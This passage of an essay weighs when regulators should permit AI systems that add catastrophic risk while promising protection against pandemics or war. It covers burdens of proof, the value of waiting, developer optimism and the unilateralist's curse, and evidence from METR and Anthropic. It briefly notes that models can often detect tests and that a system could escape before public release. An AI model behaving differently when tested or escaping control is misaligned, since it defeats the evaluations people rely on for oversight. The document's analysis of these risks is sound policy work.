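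An ambiguous background risk therefore helps the managers only if their system's protection is fairly dependable. If the protection might fail, people would still face the unknown background risk, and the system would add its own. It is much easier to claim a dependable benefit for a tested vaccine-design tool than for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

### Whether ignorance on both sides cancels out

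If nobody knows how much risk AI will add or remove, we can treat the two as cancelling out and judge AI on other grounds when we have no reason to expect more of one than the other. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children might have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The actual effects are unlikely to cancel, because a long sum of random steps tends to end far from zero. They cancel only in expectation, because the helper has no reason to think either story is more likely.

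Greaves contrasts this with *complex cluelessness*, in which people have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen consequences would be much better, some reasons to think that the alternative's would be, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no basis for giving each side a 50% chance.

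AI is like the bednet case because the reasons to expect protection and the reasons to expect danger are different in kind and don't simply offset each other. For example, AI models have solved protein problems, and AI agents have broken into websites. Giving each possibility an equal chance would not help, because the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Protection gets a 50% chance if the options are that AI lowers total risk or doesn't, but 33% if the options are that AI lowers it, raises it or leaves it unchanged. Even if every value in the two ranges were equally likely, the benefits and risks would not cancel, since the average added risk is 10.5 points and the average benefit is 4.

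Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness should trouble anyone. Choosing a job or deciding whether to go to war has the same structure, and most people make such decisions without becoming paralyzed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Mogensen draws a stronger conclusion by combining these doubts with maximality. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child a wish, while GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. But if the far future matters enormously, even a tiny effect on the chance of extinction outweighs the good done for these children, and nobody knows which donation affects that chance for the better. Giving to Make-A-Wish is therefore better on some reasonable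 probabilities, so maximality permits either gift. Mogensen concedes that this argument rests largely on intuition, since there is no proof that a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out. He extends the doubt to projects meant to prevent extinction, because we also lack good evidence that they work.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, objects that sets of probabilities tend to produce excessive scepticism when people use them to make decisions. A plausible example is a donor left unable to prefer saving a life to granting a wish. A regulator can also avoid much of the difficulty by asking a narrower question, such as how likely a billion deaths are within fifty years. That probability is hard to estimate, but estimating it doesn't require adding up every consequence for the rest of time.

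More recent work has concentrated on *unawareness*, where people have never thought of some of the outcomes that matter, or have only a vague idea of them. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safer replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and nobody realised until the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. A careful analyst in 1930 could not have assigned that danger even a low probability, because no one had thought of it. Widening the error bars helps only with dangers and benefits that someone has already imagined.

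Some philosophers conclude that people trying to do the most good over the whole future may have no reason to prefer one policy to another. This conclusion does not justify a company's decision to build AI, because it undermines the case for building as much as the case for refusing. It also gives no reason to assume that AI's unimagined harms and benefits are equal. A system that acts on its own in many settings may cause harm in more unexpected ways than a vaccine factory, though it may also find protections that nobody has thought of.

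Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggest that decision-makers set aside the consequences they are clueless about. One version bases the decision on the largest groups of people for whom the decision-maker can tell which option is better. The main objection is that this can produce circular rankings, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues propose a way to keep people with such rankings from losing money, and think their approach favours helping people in the near term over the far future. A regulator could use bracketing to ignore AI's very long-run effects. Using it to ignore only the protective benefit would require showing that the added risk is better understood.

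### Waiting for better evidence

A regulator who can't choose between approval and refusal may be able to wait. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, developed the idea that waiting has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and evidence will improve. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, since its plants might hold useful genes. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but the owner can leave it standing for a few years and then decide. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that compares only clearing it now with preserving it forever leaves out waiting, which is the best option here.

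The AI system discussed earlier changes total risk by −7 points if people can control it and by +20 if they can't. If the chance that control fails is 25%, building it now has an expected net change of −0.25 points, which is barely favourable. Suppose five years of testing would show for certain whether control works, but would reduce the eight-point benefit by a tenth because protection starts later. The regulator would then build the system only if testing showed that people could control it, for an expected change of about −4.7 points.

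This advantage doesn't depend on the 25%. With these figures, waiting is better than building now unless the regulator is more than about 96% sure that control would succeed, and better than permanent refusal if there is any chance of success. If the experts could agree only that the chance of failure was between 10% and 60%, waiting would be the best choice at every probability in that range, and therefore under all the rules above.

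Perfect tests are unrealistic, but imperfect ones could still be worth the delay. Tests that never rejected a controllable system would need to catch only about 12% of uncontrollable ones to make waiting better than building now. If they caught none, the regulator would face the same risk five years later for a smaller benefit, and the expected change would be about +0.35.

The OECD also says that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) predicts that much of the uncertainty will persist under current methods of building AI, because developers can barely explain their models' decisions and laboratory tests are unlikely to show with certainty how a model will behave elsewhere. The value of waiting can also be modest in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified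 more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

Delay can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that postponing action on climate change allows irreversible warming, even though it avoids spending money that can't be recovered. While a regulator waits for evidence about an AI system, a pandemic that the system would have stopped could strike. Bostrom also counts the people who would die during the delay but might otherwise have lived much longer. Another developer might build a similar system less carefully. In the example with perfect tests, waiting would lose its advantage if it created more than about a 22% chance of a rival adding 20 points of risk.

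## Who must prove what

A regulator who waits for better evidence about an AI system still needs a rule on whether the company may release it in the meantime. If clear evidence never arrives, that rule decides the outcome permanently. A *burden of proof* is the rule on who must supply evidence and who loses if there isn't enough of it.

### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers distinguish a duty to produce evidence from a duty to persuade. A company with a duty to produce evidence must hand over its test results or run new tests. A company with a duty to persuade must also convince the regulator, to some agreed standard, that the system is acceptable. The default is the outcome if nobody meets that standard. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the default is acquittal.

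The party that supplies most of the evidence about an AI system may not be the one that loses when the evidence is unclear. A law could require a company to publish every safety test but let it release the system unless the government shows that the system is dangerous. Another law could have government inspectors do all the testing but forbid release until the results satisfy them.

The burden of proof matters most when testers look for dangerous abilities and find none. If the testers have to prove danger, the company can release the system. But the tests may have missed dangerous abilities, because outside testers usually have less money than the company and less access to the system, and models can often detect a test.

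### How sure the regulator should be

Suppose the regulator must either permit or forbid a system. Let *p* be the probability that its net effect is good, meaning that it lowers total risk. Let *H* be the average cost of permitting a system that turns out to be harmful, and *L* the average cost of forbidding one that would have helped. Permitting the system has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and forbidding it has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Permitting is better when:

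*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If wrongly permitting something is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the regulator should be at least 90% confident that its net effect is good before permitting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that ratio means a jury should be about 91% sure of guilt before it convicts.

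In the earlier example, a system changes total risk by −7 points if people can control it and by +20 if they can't, so it is justified only if the probability of control is above 20/27, or about 74%. That threshold treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If an AI catastrophe were twice as bad as any other, losing control would add the equivalent of 40 points of risk. Keeping control would reduce risk by only six, because the one point of AI risk that remains would count as two against eight points of protection. The threshold would rise to about 87%. If an AI catastrophe were eight times as bad, that one point would cancel the whole benefit, and no amount of confidence in control would justify the system.

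The threshold therefore already reflects the severity of the harm. A regulator might set it at 90% because wrongly permitting a system would do nine times as much harm as wrongly forbidding it, and then multiply the harm by nine again because catastrophes are so grave. This makes the ratio 81 to 1 and raises the threshold to almost 99%. A system with a 95% chance of being protective would then be forbidden, although by the regulator's original figures the expected harm of forbidding it is about twice that of permitting it. Weak evidence is also a poor reason to raise the threshold, since it should already have affected *p*.

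A temporary refusal gives up less benefit than a permanent one, so approval does require more certainty. That is why the regulator in this example needed to be about 96% sure when five years of decisive testing was an option.

How much evidence the company needs also depends on how confident the regulator was at the start that the system is protective. To go from 50% to 90% confidence, a regulator needs evidence that is nine times as likely if the system is protective as if it is harmful. For a regulator who starts at 80%, that ratio only has to be 2.25 to reach the same 90%.

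### Why developers might carry the burden

An AI company usually knows more than anyone else about how its system behaves. In 1995, when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to continue an old case about French nuclear tests, Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote a dissent that favoured reversing the burden of proof where damage might be irreversible, because the party causing the danger may hold most of the information about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies his reasoning to AI and argues that governments should not allow AI products onto the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence.

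Weeramantry's reasoning strongly supports making developers produce evidence about added risk, but gives less support for making them produce all the evidence. An AI company has no special knowledge of how likely a nuclear war is or whether governments would distribute a new drug, and public health agencies know more than it does about the background risk of pandemics. A sensible rule could require each party to produce the evidence it can most easily get, and still make the company lose if the combined evidence is insufficient.

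Developers also impose the risk on other people and collect much of the profit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, compares them to fossil fuel companies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, since customers pay for the fuel while everyone bears the damage to the climate. He wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Profits can also bias a developer's own estimates. But protective benefits reach outsiders too. A company that stopped a pandemic would earn only a small part of what the saved lives were worth, so one that cares only about profit may invest too little in both protection and safety. The argument from profit best supports making the company pay for the tests.

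Supporters of placing the burden of proof on developers can point to rules for other hazardous activities. US drug makers must show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Druzin and colleagues cite a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic that required countries wanting to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless. They also cite the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not go ahead if people don't fully understand their possible harms.

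The law is less settled than these examples suggest. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help interpret their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed burden doesn't yet have enough international support. Weeramantry's dissent is an argument for changing the law and has to be judged on its merits.

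They mainly argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI's existential risk. Human rights law binds states, not companies, but it requires states to protect people from threats to life. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to act on "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in one case it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. This standard requires less evidence than the "real and immediate risk" that the European Court of Human Rights has required in cases about police protection. However, the committee also lists life-threatening diseases among the threats states should address. If states must protect people from AI, they must also protect them from pandemics, so the duty doesn't determine what to do about a system that might affect both risks.

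The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It doesn't say who must produce the evidence. The scientific condition is an added-risk test because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe, not that it would prevent other catastrophes. The public support condition concerns consent, which better evidence cannot replace.

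A permanent ban, by contrast, gives developers no legal standard to meet, whatever evidence they have. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a US bill of that kind, which would also create a federal department to police the industry. Congress could still repeal such a law if the evidence changed.

### Whether developers must prove the benefits too

Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Regulators need evidence of both because they weigh side effects against benefits. For example, they accept side effects from many chemotherapy drugs that they would not accept from a headache pill.

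Most products don't face this requirement. A toy maker doesn't have to prove that children will enjoy a toy, because buyers can find that out for themselves. But nobody can tell by using an AI system whether it has made a pandemic less likely, and many people exposed to its dangers never chose to buy it.

An AI company should have to prove protective benefits only if it needs them to win approval. Under an added-risk test it doesn't need them, so it can leave its claims about pandemics unproved. But if a company adds 4% risk and asks for approval because its system will prevent other disasters, it is relying on those claims and should have to support them. Similarly, in many courts a defendant who admits killing someone but pleads self-defence must at least produce some evidence of it.

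The same principle applies to other claims about the baseline. If the company says that a reckless rival will build the system anyway, it should produce evidence about the rival. If critics say that disease monitoring and safer software could do the same job, they or the government should show how well those would work.

The law professor John McGinnis, whose work Druzin and colleagues discuss, objects that a strong precautionary principle neglects the benefits of innovation, and he asks why regulators should discount those benefits more than the risks. That's a fair question, but requiring evidence of a benefit is different from discounting it. The regulator can demand trials of the company's drug-design tool and then count whatever benefit the results make likely, which is much less harsh than counting the benefit as zero until the company proves it beyond doubt.

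McGinnis also argues that substantial benefits are certain, while there is no consensus about existential risk. But those benefits come from AI progress in general, so a company that relies on a protective benefit still has to show it.

Requiring the company to prove each half of its case separately can be too strict. Suppose the added risk is estimated at 3 points, with a standard error of 2, and the protective benefit at 8 points, with a standard error of 3. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and a regulator wants 90% confidence in the result.

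| What the company must show with 90% confidence | Added risk | Benefit | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half separately | At most 5.6 | At least 4.2 | +1.4, so refuse |
| The combined effect | – | – | At most −0.4, so permit |

The first method assumes that the added risk is near the top of its range while the benefit is near the bottom of its range, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. The combined estimate is −5 points, and the chance that the true net change is below zero is about 92%. If the company has to pass a 90% test, it should have to pass it once, for the net effect. The regulator can still require evidence on both the risk and the benefit.

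### Whether the burden is possible to meet

Nobody can literally prove that a superintelligence will be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that building one would kill everyone, agree. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of a computer whose circuit diagram seems to guarantee that a program cannot change a memory cell without writing to it. The proof assumes ideal transistors, but real ones behave differently, so an attack called rowhammer can flip the cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side until the electrical disturbance affects it.

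Yudkowsky and Soares say they approve of society taking justified risks. They want people to stop trying to build superintelligence because they expect disaster if it is built with present knowledge, not because a small doubt remains. In the formula, they put *p* so low that the system would fail almost any threshold. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on who carries the burden of proof, though someone less sure of disaster may well need a rule about that burden to reach the same policy.

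A standard short of proof can still be impossible to meet by testing alone. To be 90% confident that a failure happens in fewer than 1% of trials, a company would need about 230 independent trials without a failure. It could run that many trials of a drug-design program on known viruses, but it can't run 230 fifty-year periods with a superintelligence, and laboratory tests are a poor substitute. The company would need other support, such as an understanding of how the system makes its decisions or physical limits on what it can do.

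Critics say that a demanding burden of proof amounts to a ban. They are probably right about superintelligence at present, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* openly calls for a prohibition. The objection is weaker for narrower systems, because a tool that proposes molecules and can't act on its own is much easier to test. A regulator should say in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise a company could spend years trying to meet a burden that no result would satisfy.

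Companies may also learn to satisfy the rule without making anything safer. A regulator might accept thousands of pages of paperwork that only the largest developers can afford to produce, or proof of some narrow property that has little to do with catastrophe, such as never using a racial slur. Any rule that requires evidence carries these risks, and they are a reason to have people outside the company choose the tests.

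### Precaution in both directions

The *precautionary principle* is that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment gives a moderate version, in which a lack of full certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This version doesn't require a ban on everything that might be dangerous.

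The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing", because it can forbid both regulation and inaction. If an AI system might cause a catastrophe but might also stop a pandemic, the principle forbids both building it and refusing to build it.

Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself favours precaution when people face a potentially catastrophic danger and cannot assign it a probability. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle recommends a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means. Druzin and colleagues take this to support regulating AI. But engineered pandemics and nuclear war are also potentially catastrophic and hard to assign probabilities to, so the principle also applies to refusing an AI system that might protect against them. To choose between allowing and refusing the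 system, a regulator has to consider what else could reduce each danger and which mistake people could later correct. If safer tools can provide most of the protection, precaution favours using them and holding back the riskier system.

The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite rule, the *proactionary principle*, in 2004. He argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict a technology, because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, and that people should count the opportunities they lose by giving a technology up. This works well for most inventions. A company that had to prove every kitchen appliance safe in advance might never sell one, and when an appliance does turn out to be dangerous, the harm is limited, people notice, and the company can recall it.

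The formula above can produce either More's rule or a strong precautionary rule, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrongly forbidding a technology is nine times as harmful as wrongly permitting it, permission needs only 10% confidence that permitting it is right. That threshold may be about right for ordinary software, but it is much harder to defend for a system that might kill a billion people, unless forbidding the system would probably lead to a disaster on a similar scale. Someone who applies the proactionary principle to superintelligence therefore needs evidence for the protective benefit. Under More's rule, critics must also prove a danger using information that the developer may hold and has no duty to share.

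### What current rules and proposals require

In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that the state focus on getting better evidence. They wanted developers to publish information about their systems and outsiders to be able to check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". They also recommended legal protection for independent researchers who test models and employees who report problems, and a system for collecting reports of harm after release, like those regulators use for the side effects of drugs. They wanted policymakers to consider simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as well as harms that had already happened. These measures mostly concern the duty to produce evidence. The report took no position on any particular bill.

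California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Laws of this kind require developers to say what they are doing about severe risks, but not to persuade a regulator before release.

Federal practice has moved closer to prior approval than the written rules have. An executive order provides for voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Gillibrand's office, a group of senators asked for a public framework in law instead. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and released it widely only after the Trump administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as formalising government approval.

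Officials can face demands for evidence too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models. Four members of Congress from both parties asked it to explain the decision and the "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to Liccardo's office (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). A regulator who had set a threshold by estimating the harm from errors could answer that question, and critics could then dispute those estimates.

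Three bills now before Congress or in draft would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check the models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and public release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

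| Rule or proposal | Who supplies or checks the evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Mainly developers | Release can go ahead |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Release can go ahead unless the government blocks it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Depends on the government's safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
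| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not specified | No superintelligence |

Testing before internal use matters because a system could escape or help someone build a weapon before any public release. The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders through unintended actions. Liability, like compulsory insurance, gives a developer a financial reason to look for evidence of danger, but no company could compensate people for a billion deaths. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

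Other proposals would leave more of the burden on the government or on victims. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that combines the power to block models with a duty of care for companies. Under an ordinary duty of care, the accuser must show that the company was careless, usually after the harm has occurred. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft from Anthropic would make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. By contrast, dozens of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations before deployment.

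The three main bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, require tests for danger. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems "unacceptably dangerous", which leaves open whether protection against pandemics or war could make a danger acceptable. If it could, developers would have strong reason to cite that protection, and the regulator would need a standard of evidence for protective benefits too.

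## Optimism and self-interest among AI developers

If protection against pandemics or war could make a dangerous model acceptable, regulators would hear about that protection mainly from the people who want to release the model. The managers in the running example supplied every figure in their case, and being slightly too hopeful about each one would be enough to make their answer wrong. They put the added risk at 4% and the protective benefit at five percentage points. If the true figures are 5% and four points, total risk rises to about 10.7%, which is more than the 10% people already face.

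### Four sources of excess hope

*Optimism bias* is a systematic tendency to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. People show it even when they gain nothing by it, as when students expect to finish an essay days earlier than they do. *Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. A manager whose shares depend on a drug's approval might sincerely blame a failed trial on bad luck and treat a successful one as proof. *Strategic overstatement* means claiming more than one believes, so it can occur even when the belief is accurate. The manager might privately expect two points of protection but tell the regulator to expect five.

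*Selection* can make the staff of AI companies too optimistic even if nobody is biased. Suppose a thousand engineers honestly estimate AI's effect on the world, and their errors cancel out on average. If the most hopeful hundred take jobs at AI companies, those companies' staff will be too hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes making a choice of this kind. He started out as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research.

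AI development may attract people who expect AI to be powerful more than people who expect it to be good. Someone who thinks AI will never be powerful has little reason to build it or fear it. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, and the Anthropic researcher mentioned earlier put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. People selected this way would tend to overestimate both the added risk and the protective benefit, so their estimate of the net change could be too high or too low.

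The right remedy for overoptimistic claims depends on their cause. Fines for false statements deter managers who lie, but not those who believe what they say. Outside review helps against motivated reasoning, though reviewers may share the usual optimism about new technology. To correct for optimists being more likely to join AI companies, a regulator has to ask people who saw the same evidence and decided not to join.

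### The most hopeful of five

Selection matters more when a single builder is enough. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, the action happens whenever the most hopeful of them favours it. (The optimizer's curse arises when one judge compares many options, and this one when many judges consider the same option.)

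Suppose five companies estimate how the same AI system would change total risk. Their estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the most optimistic of the five estimates will be too optimistic by about 1.16 standard deviations, or 5.8 percentage points.

If the system would add two points to total risk, each company has about a 34% chance of wrongly concluding that it is protective. The chance that at least one of the five companies makes this mistake and builds the system is 88%. If the companies had to act on the average of their estimates, the chance of a mistake would fall to 19%.

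Real AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are correlated. If three-quarters of the variance in their errors is shared by all five, the most optimistic company is only about 0.58 standard deviations too optimistic. But averaging their judgements also helps less, because shared errors don't cancel out, and acting on the average would still go wrong 33% of the time.

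The same arithmetic can lead to too much caution. If five governments can each block a system that would lower total risk by two points, there is an 88% chance that at least one wrongly does so. The curse is therefore a reason to pool judgements, and it favours restraint only where one party can act alone.

It also applies imperfectly to today's industry, because several companies are already building advanced AI. If only one company of five were willing to build something, it would have good reason to doubt its own estimate. Agreement among several companies is some reassurance, but less than it seems, because each drew its staff from the more optimistic members of the same profession.

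### Claims that AI will help the climate

AI companies already weigh a promised benefit against a measured harm when they discuss the climate. They often say that AI will prevent more emissions elsewhere than their data centres cause. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined the support for this claim in eight prominent documents. Four came from Microsoft and one from Google. The others were two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and a research paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues.

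Joshi split these documents into 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, and coded each for the type of AI involved and the type of evidence cited. If a claim cited several sources, Joshi counted only the strongest.

| Strongest evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic papers | 26% |
| Corporate reports or websites | 29% |
| News media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers | 8% |
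| Nothing | 36% |

Some of the citations provided little evidence. Google had said that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, and Joshi traced this claim to a 2021 blog post by a consulting firm, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google also estimated that solar panels installed with help from its mapping tool in 2024 would avoid about six million tonnes of emissions over their lifetimes, roughly 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. But Google should have counted only the emissions avoided because of the tool, and its figure includes panels that people would have installed anyway. An AI company could make the same mistake by taking credit for every life saved by a vaccine it had helped to design.

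Joshi also found that 150 of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, such as software that predicts the wind or reads satellite images. Only four concerned general-purpose chatbots and similar tools, which Joshi expects to cause most of the growth in energy use. The separability problem applies here too, since people could have the wind forecasts without the chatbots. However, Joshi's "traditional" category includes chatbots trained on narrow material and 17 claims about AI of an unclear type, so part of the contrast comes from how the categories were defined.

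Several campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth US, contributed to the audit. Joshi published the coded claims, so others can check them. The larger limitation is that the audit measures citations, and an uncited claim may still be true. Joshi didn't examine the mathematical models behind the global estimates. Joshi also didn't code claims about AI's harms, so the audit can't show that companies support their claims worse than their critics do.

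The IEA was much more favourable. In a presentation quoted by Joshi, it said that under the right conditions the potential savings "far outweigh" the direct emissions. Desmarais, in *AI greenwashing*, reports the agency's estimate that AI could cut global emissions by up to 5% by 2035. The IEA doesn't sell AI, although employees of Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were among the reviewers of its report. It estimated what AI could save if people used it widely and well, which is compatible with Joshi's finding that many individual claims have little evidence behind them.

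Joshi calls the companies' claims greenwashing, which suggests strategic overstatement. But sincere enthusiasts might leave out just as many footnotes, so the audit doesn't establish whether the companies were being strategic or sincere.

### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

People can be too optimistic about AI even if they don't sell it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

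| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| Programmers, after finishing | 20% shorter |
| Economists | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

Self-interest explains little of this error, because the programmers were judging their own work and the outside experts could earn up to $50 for an accurate prediction. The programmers' impression was hardly more accurate after they did the tasks, which is a reason for caution about relying on a developer's sense of how well its own tools work.

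The trial is now out of date because it tested tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 (METR, 2026). The ten programmers who returned took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

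The forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong in early 2025 but may have been about right a year later, so optimists about a fast-moving technology can be wrong mainly about timing.

Self-reports should still get less weight than measurements. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably keener on AI than the rest.

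### Forecasts of what AI can do

Company leaders have predicted AI's abilities fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

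Some of the other forecasts were far too low. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

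A regulator who had halved every capability forecast from a company leader would have done worse than one who believed the leaders and allowed for some delay. Leaders have a stronger motive to exaggerate, but they also have better information, because they see models before the public does and decide what their companies build next. Still, the test covered only 18 months, and progress sped up during that time, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have looked good.

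The same record shows why accurate forecasts of AI's capabilities don't establish that forecasts of its benefits are accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, but the wider economy had changed little. A lower risk of pandemics is at least as far removed from a test score as economic growth is, so a leader who correctly predicts that a model will design good drugs has predicted only one step toward lowering that risk.

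### What Anthropic published about its own speed

Developers can also understate a danger. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

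In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

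METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out the company's doubt, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. Optimism bias is a poor explanation for the omission, since Anthropic had written the doubt down. The wording may have been strategic, or someone may have preferred a simpler statement.

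Most of METR's team then estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Faster individual work does not speed up model improvement by the same factor, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for a model to train.

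Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers accelerate. That danger is real, but the redactions also mean that the company with the most at stake decides how much of the evidence everyone else can see. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

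METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticised the company's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk was very low. That criticism doesn't establish whether the risk was low. It is also unfair to treat Anthropic as the worst offender because of these reviews, since a company that never gives evaluators access can't receive a bad review.

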